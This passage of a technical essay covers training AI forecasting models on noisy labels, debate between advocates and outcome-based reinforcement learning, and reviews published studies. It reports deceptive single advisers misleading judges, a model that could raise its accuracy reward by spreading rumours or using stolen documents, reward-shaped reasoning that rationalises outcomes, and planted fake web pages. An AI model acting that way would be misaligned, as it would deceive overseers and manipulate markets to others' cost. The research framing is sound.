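|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Finding the flipped labels can't fully explain the last column, because the method also scored 52.8% when no labels were flipped. It reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, and also of 11–13% of the others. Detecting flips is hard even in theory. Luo and colleagues show that if two outputs' true scores differ by 1 and a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even someone who knew the scores would be wrong 27% of the time about whether a single label was flipped.

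The method first trains a model in the ordinary way on all the labels, then looks for labels that contradict it. If most labels are wrong, this first model learns the wrong preferences, and the labels it contradicts most strongly are the correct ones. The random flips in this experiment don't test that case, because they always left at least 70% of the original labels intact.

### Tracing harmful labels from a small trusted set

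Influence functions estimate how the reward model's error on a separate set of trusted comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. If the error would rise, the label is probably harmful. This method doesn't assume that most training labels are right, because it judges each one by its effect on the trusted set.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset. They changed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones, then ranked all the labels by estimated harm. A randomly chosen altered label ranked above a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and the other ranking methods they tried reached about 60%.

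The method also helped find mistakes in the original dataset. When people checked the 100 labels it rated most harmful, they judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. They judged 38 of the flagged labels to be correct, so a developer shouldn't reverse every label the method flags. Adding up the estimates for each labeler would probably be more reliable than acting on single labels, and would show whose work to review first.

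As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the altered labels if they came from the same kind of data. With a trusted set from a different dataset, the figure fell from 80% to 62%.

A developer who doubts the experts should build the trusted set from outcomes, since an expert-checked set would teach the model that expert's mistakes. But 50 outcomes are too few in a noisy field. If risers are worse than other shares but still win 45% of the time, they will win more than half of 50 pairs about one time in five, and the method would then flag the wrong labels. Min and colleagues also altered fewer than 7% of the labels. The logic still applies when most labels are wrong, but the estimates are for small changes to an already trained model, and correcting most of a dataset is a large change. A developer who thinks most labels are wrong should correct some of them, retrain and measure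 again.

### Debate between advocates

All these methods need some labelers whose answers contain information about the correct answer. If no labeler has time to read a 300-page company filing, weighting the labelers' opinions of a summary of it won't help. One proposal is to have two advocates who have read the filing argue for opposite answers in front of the labeler, which relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

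In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with 19 people, most of them experienced debaters. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they hadn't read. The debaters had read it and could show the judge short quotations that the software had checked. For comparison, other sessions gave the judge a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter than the sessions with an adviser.

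After debates, 46% of the judges' mistakes came from the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less as debaters become more skilled. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, 52% of their mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the evidence, a problem that should get worse with a more skilled adviser. In a later experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges did worse than chance against a single model trained to persuade. This fits the pattern, but bugs in the training make it weak evidence.

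When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that the model may not have been good enough at arguing or deceiving. Models have improved so much since 2023 that this result is a poor guide to how well debate between current models would work.

The experiment's questions were also easier to judge than financial ones in two ways. The story contained the answer, whereas no filing contains next month's share price, so advocates in a financial debate could show a labeler what she had overlooked but couldn't settle the question. In 91% of the experiment's debates, the judges also began within five points of 50%, so they had no opinion to give up. A trend-chaser begins with a firm belief and may side with the advocate who shares it. A developer can check whether debates help by asking the labeler for her probability before and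 after each one and scoring both against outcomes. The debates are worth paying for only if the later probabilities are better.

### Signs that the model has learned the labelers' mistakes

A reward model can look excellent on every measure that uses labels and still be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong patterns in noisy labels. To detect this, the developer has to set aside some outcomes and never fit the model to them.

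The reward model should then be tested on both new labels and the reserved outcomes. If it predicts 75% of new labels but picks the better trade in only 44% of 400 independent pairs, it has learned the labelers' preferences, and they tend to prefer the worse trade. The margin of error on 400 pairs is about five points, so 44% is probably worse than chance. If it predicts only 55% of labels but also 55% of outcomes, the labels are noisy but favor the better trade more often than not, and more labels should help.

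The developer can check for two problems before training the main model. If labelers with poor track records get high values of β, or good ones get negative values, the fitted direction is probably wrong. If the signs of β change when the developer repeats the fit from different starting points, the data don't determine the direction, and the developer needs more outcomes.

During training, the developer should plot the average reward and the results on known outcomes on the same chart. If the results improve and then decline while the reward keeps rising, the developer can go back to the version with the best results. If the results fall from the start, the developer has to fix the reward model before training again.

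## Training on outcomes instead of opinions

A developer with outcomes for thousands of questions can skip the reward model and reward the main model directly for accurate forecasts. Researchers call this outcome-based reinforcement learning. It keeps the labelers' shared mistakes out of training, because nobody's opinion affects the reward. But outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck, and it is hard to remove clues to the answers of old questions.

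### How a forecast earns its reward

The model receives a question, such as whether a company will beat its earnings forecast, along with news from before a certain date. It reasons in writing and finishes with a probability. Once the event resolves, the reward is the negative of the Brier score, so a perfect forecast gets 0 and a completely confident wrong one gets −1. Because the Brier score is proper, the model gets the highest average reward by giving the probability that its evidence supports. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithmic score instead. It hides all later information from the forecasting model and has a separate resolver look up the outcome.

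Training compares several attempts by the model at the same question. Suppose four attempts end in forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The developer subtracts the average reward of the four from each attempt's reward. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

| Forecast | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't | Average if the true chance is 70% |
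|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

After a single event, training favours a forecast of 80% over one of 70% if the event happened, and a forecast of 50% if it didn't. The 70% forecast scores best only over many events.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they chose a random date before its scheduled close and gave the model headlines from before that date. In a second round, they added 100,000 software-generated questions. They tested the trained model on 1,265 later questions. The calibration error below is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

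| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| Polymarket's price | 0.151 | 4.3 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The researchers also simulated a one-share bet on every question, at the market price plus a cent for costs. The trained model made $52 and o1 made $39.

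A forecaster less accurate than the market price can still make money by trading against it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, the true chance is 63% and the model's forecast is 80%. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, but it correctly indicates that the price is too low, and buying at 61 cents makes 2 cents on average. If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14 either way, so the $13 gap between the two models could easily be due to chance. The simulation also assumed that someone would accept every order near the last quoted price, whereas real counterparties choose which orders to accept.

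### Rewarding the answer as well as the probability

Some questions, such as who will be the next prime minister, need an answer as well as a probability. If the developer rewards only correct answers, expressing doubt does not increase the model's reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had the model state its confidence along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence.

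If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chance honestly. This would not always hold with the logarithmic score. A model that honestly reported 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, but it could get zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that the combination works with scoring rules that have a worst possible score.

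They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and deleted some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often couldn't be sure. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 37 points, while the combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy with an error of 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the error was 40 points before training, 46 after training for correctness alone and 21 after training with the combined reward. These questions had fixed answers, so the experiment is better evidence about calibration than about forecasting.

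*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reward to questions about future events. A language model drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and checks reduced these to about 52,000. The reward discouraged guesses on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, and the model learned to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Adding an extra point for a correct answer raises that average to 0.11, and with this change the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

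The final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. The questions came from news outlets the final model hadn't trained on. Some larger models gave more correct answers.

### Experts and outcomes on the same research ideas

Unlike these experiments, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained model with the kind of expert a developer might hire as a labeler. The task was to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. The researchers took ideas and results from conference papers and counted the idea that won on more of the standard tests as the better one.

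They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, using supervised learning on the winners rather than reinforcement learning. They also let it search papers published before June 2024. Every test pair included at least one idea published after that date.

For the human comparison, 25 researchers who specialised in language processing judged the pairs, five for each of five topics. They had published an average of 19 papers each and spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the five picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), while the trained model picked it in 29 (64.4%).

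Forty-five pairs are too few to distinguish 48.9% from a coin toss. The experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, so the result suggests that their judgment was useless on this task rather than harmful. Reversing their answers would have gained one pair. The model's lead is also uncertain. If exactly one side was right on 23 of the pairs, the model was right on 15 and the experts on 8, and chance alone would give the model at least that large a lead about one time in ten.

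The experts shared some intuitions, but these didn't predict the winner. On average, they agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for groups of five people tossing coins. The researchers report that people were often misled when the more mathematical idea failed, and a shared error like that could push accuracy below chance on one kind of pair. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results gave 60% accuracy, but the best of five coin-tossers would usually do at least as well on so few pairs.

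The evidence that the model learned from outcomes is much stronger, because the full test had 1,585 pairs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 51.4%, which the researchers describe as chance, to 77.0%. The scoring was stricter for models than for people. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to be right both times, so a model guessing at random each time would score 25%. Some of the 26-point gain may therefore come from answering more consistently rather than judging better.

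The researchers also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each compared with an existing method, and it was right on 21. This makes it unlikely that the results were simply in the model's training data, although random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

Wen and colleagues didn't train a second model on the experts' answers, so the study doesn't directly compare training on outcomes with training on opinions. But if the experts' majority vote is no better than chance, a model trained on more of their labels would learn only their shared intuitions.

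*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a follow-up, used about 11,500 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and a much smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. After training on outcomes, the model was right on 77.1% of the study's own test pairs under the same strict scoring, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the model's training data could have included information about some of them.

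The skill carried over only partly to other data. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best version scored 67.5%, about ten points below their own system. On newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the best version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Developers can therefore expect outcome training to help mostly on questions like those used in training.

### Why markets have no equivalent of self-play

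Go programs made the same shift from opinions to outcomes. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict human players' moves. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing at random. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with a reward that depended only on who won. It then beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero was better at winning than a program trained on human games, even though it predicted professionals' moves less accurately.

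Self-play works in Go because a computer can apply the rules exactly, so it can work out the result of every move and play as many games as the developer's budget allows. A share price depends on what other people decide to do, and nobody has exact rules for predicting that. Old price data come from a market in which the model wasn't trading, so they can't show how others would have responded to its orders. A developer could program simulated traders to respond, but the model would then learn to exploit the programmer's assumptions. If the simulated traders chased trends more than real ones do, the model would bet against trends too heavily.

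A model can learn to beat opponents who adapt to it if the game can be simulated. Poker's deck and rules are known, so programs can practice against themselves, and some that learned this way have beaten leading professionals. Markets have no comparable simulator, so a model has to learn from real outcomes.

### Waiting for outcomes

Most experiments avoid the wait by using past events that came after the model's training data ended. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) waits for outcomes, but only for a day. At 8 p.m. the system gives the model 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and makes forecasts, and the system saves the model's searches and reasoning. The following evening the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model.

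After eight days of this, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had generally become more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers tested every daily version on the same 500 questions, so easier questions can't explain the improvement.

On average, 36% of questions had no outcome available on time, and the system discarded them. This could bias the training. If companies tend to publish bad results late, for example, good results will be overrepresented in the remaining questions. Checking again a few days later would recover some of the missing outcomes.

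Daily questions also teach a model to forecast a day ahead, which may not help it forecast five years ahead. For questions that take months or years to resolve, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a later prediction-market price as a provisional label. A forecast made in December about a rocket launch by June could be compared with February's price, which would reflect any test flights in between.

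### Luck and market prices

A single outcome is a very noisy label. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, its outcome is recorded as 1 or 0, and the average squared distance between that label and 0.6 is 0.24. For a market price of 65%, the squared distance is only 0.0025.

But averaging over many events reduces the error in outcomes and not a consistent error in prices. Over N similar, independent events, the expected squared error of the average outcome is 0.24/N. After 96 events it is down to 0.0025, the squared error of a price that is consistently off by 5 percentage points. Prices can be off by about this much, as they were on Manifold for questions about people's own goals. With more than 96 events, outcomes are a better guide than such prices. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend prices for rare kinds of events and outcomes for common ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting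 and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also warns that prices may reflect thin trading and herding.

A model that learns to reproduce the current share price perfectly also can't help a trader find a profitable bet, because its estimate will always match the price. Next month's price is a better training target, because for a trader that is the outcome.

Developers can combine market prices and outcomes in one label. Lee and colleagues describe a method by Halawi and co-authors that counts a forecast as correct if it falls between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted. This keeps one lucky result from pulling the model's forecast all the way to 100%.

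Open-ended questions also reduce the role of luck. Chandak and colleagues point out that bad reasoning leads to the right answer on about half of yes-or-no questions, but rarely to the correct name of the next prime minister. Using more questions helps too, if they cover different periods. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic questions from a boom may do badly in a downturn, and adding more questions from the same boom won't fix that.

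### Answers that leak into old questions

Questions about past events are useful for training only if the model can't find out what happened. The most obvious risk is that the model remembers the outcome from its training data, so researchers use events that happened after that data ends. A model can also learn the outcome when a question is repeated during training, so Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once.

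A forecasting question may contain its own answer. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' software had selected did, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. The researchers had a language model rewrite the revealing passages, then discarded any question that still contained the answer. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed these and other checks produced better results than training on 30,000 that had only had the leaks removed.

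News articles can also leak answers, since publishers update old pages. Chandak and colleagues used saved monthly copies of news sites and gave the model no articles from the month before each question resolved. Turtel and colleagues had another AI model check the articles for information from after the forecast date.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose that in June a developer collects every question of the form "Will this happen by December?" that has already resolved. Nearly all the answers will be yes, because a no usually can't be confirmed until December. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by including only questions whose original closing date had passed.

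### Forecasts that become too extreme

A model trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. A common training algorithm makes this worse by dividing each result by the spread of rewards across the attempts. In the earlier example with a true chance of 70%, this changes the average results for the four forecasts to −0.64, −0.07, +0.29 and +0.42, so training favours 80% over the correct 70%. The four rewards are close together when the event happens and far apart when it doesn't, so the division increases a bold forecast's gains relative to its losses.

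In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3% of forecasts made with the division were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. An extreme forecast such as 3% can be right, but 0% is always wrong for an event that is merely unlikely. Besides removing the division, developers can stop training earlier or use the harsher logarithmic score.

A simpler remedy is to correct the model's probabilities without retraining it, as a developer might correct an overconfident labeler's. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a learned correction did better than training the model for forecasting. A developer should therefore compare an outcome-trained model with the corrected original, since the training is worthwhile only if it improves forecasts more than the correction does.

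### Reasoning that fits the outcome

Outcome rewards can reinforce bad arguments. If a model predicts that a share will rise because the company has a new logo, and the share does rise, training makes the model more likely to use that argument again. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding single outcomes can produce reasoning that explains the result rather than follows from the evidence.

Wen and colleagues' results fit this concern. They had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning about the training pairs, kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer, and trained the model on it. The model was then 48% accurate, compared with 77% after training on outcomes alone. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound, because a model that is right about half the time will often reach the right answer through a bad argument.

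Mule and colleagues rewarded correct predictions and a required format, and one version of their model stopped giving reasons at all. When they penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences. Another version often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions had no dates. That version had the best score on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, so the quality of a model's stated reasons may reveal little about the quality of its forecasts.

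Starting with a small set of good explanations helped in some of their runs. Xu and colleagues describe rewarding the model for matching how often an event happened in similar situations, instead of one result. This approach depends on deciding which situations are similar, and frequencies from small groups are still noisy. Until such methods have a better record, a developer should rely on the tested probability and check the explanation separately.

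### Why the final test has to be live

Filtering can't prove that an old question has no leaks, so a developer should freeze the final version of the model, record its forecasts about events that haven't happened yet, and wait for the outcomes. Xu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well scores from reconstructed past information match live performance.

A live test prevents a model from remembering the answer, but not from copying someone else's forecast. Han and colleagues let their models visit Polymarket and similar sites, so some of the improvement might have come from learning to look up the odds. That may be fine for a model that only has to inform people, but it doesn't help a model beat the market. The test should therefore measure whether the model's forecasts add any information to the current price. Live web searches also expose the model to fabricated pages, which someone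 might plant to profit in the market.

If the developer intends to trade, the last stage should use small amounts of real money. Until the developer places real orders, it can't know which ones other traders will accept or how far prices will move in response.

### When the model changes the market

A model can pass a live test and then lose its advantage because people use it. Suppose it values a $100 share at $105. If the model is right, the first user to buy makes $5 a share, but as more users buy, the price rises to $105 and the forecast no longer makes anyone money. If the share is worth only $95, the buyers have all made the same mistake and pushed the price further above its value.

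A model's popularity can also corrupt its training data. If a widely followed model predicts that a share will rise tomorrow, its users may buy enough to make that happen. The model is then rewarded for a forecast that was correct only because people believed it. Rewards based on longer periods would help, since a price that rose only because of the forecast should eventually fall back. The developer could also withhold a random share of forecasts from users and check whether the published ones are more accurate. Xu and colleagues list this kind of feedback as an open problem in the field and say that existing tests haven't yet established how large it is.

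### What people still have to supply

Training on outcomes still requires people to choose the goal, such as how much risk a pensioner should take, and the questions, deadlines and sources that define each outcome. Han and colleagues' system uses language models to remove questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle objectively, but the researchers wrote the criteria. A developer who trains a model on whatever questions are easiest to collect may end up with a model whose expertise is mostly in sport and US politics.

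Someone must also decide which ways of making accurate forecasts are acceptable. The Brier score is the same whether a forecast comes from a public filing or a stolen document. A model with access to social media could improve its score by spreading a rumour that makes its forecast come true. A reward for accuracy won't discourage such methods, so developers have to rule them out by limiting what the model can access and do. Rewarding accuracy didn't ensure readable writing either. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, some versions of the model mixed Chinese and English or produced gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for it.

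Human judgment is still the only label available for much of what a model produces. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. For investment advice, a developer could ask people whether the explanation is clear and suits the client, and score the underlying forecast against outcomes. Keeping the two labels separate keeps good writing from raising the score of a bad forecast.

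Experts' forecasts can be useful inputs even when they make poor labels. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the model market prices to consider, and a developer could also give it experts' opinions and track records. Training on outcomes would then teach the model when to follow an expert, when to ignore her and, if her errors are consistent enough, when to predict the opposite of what she does.
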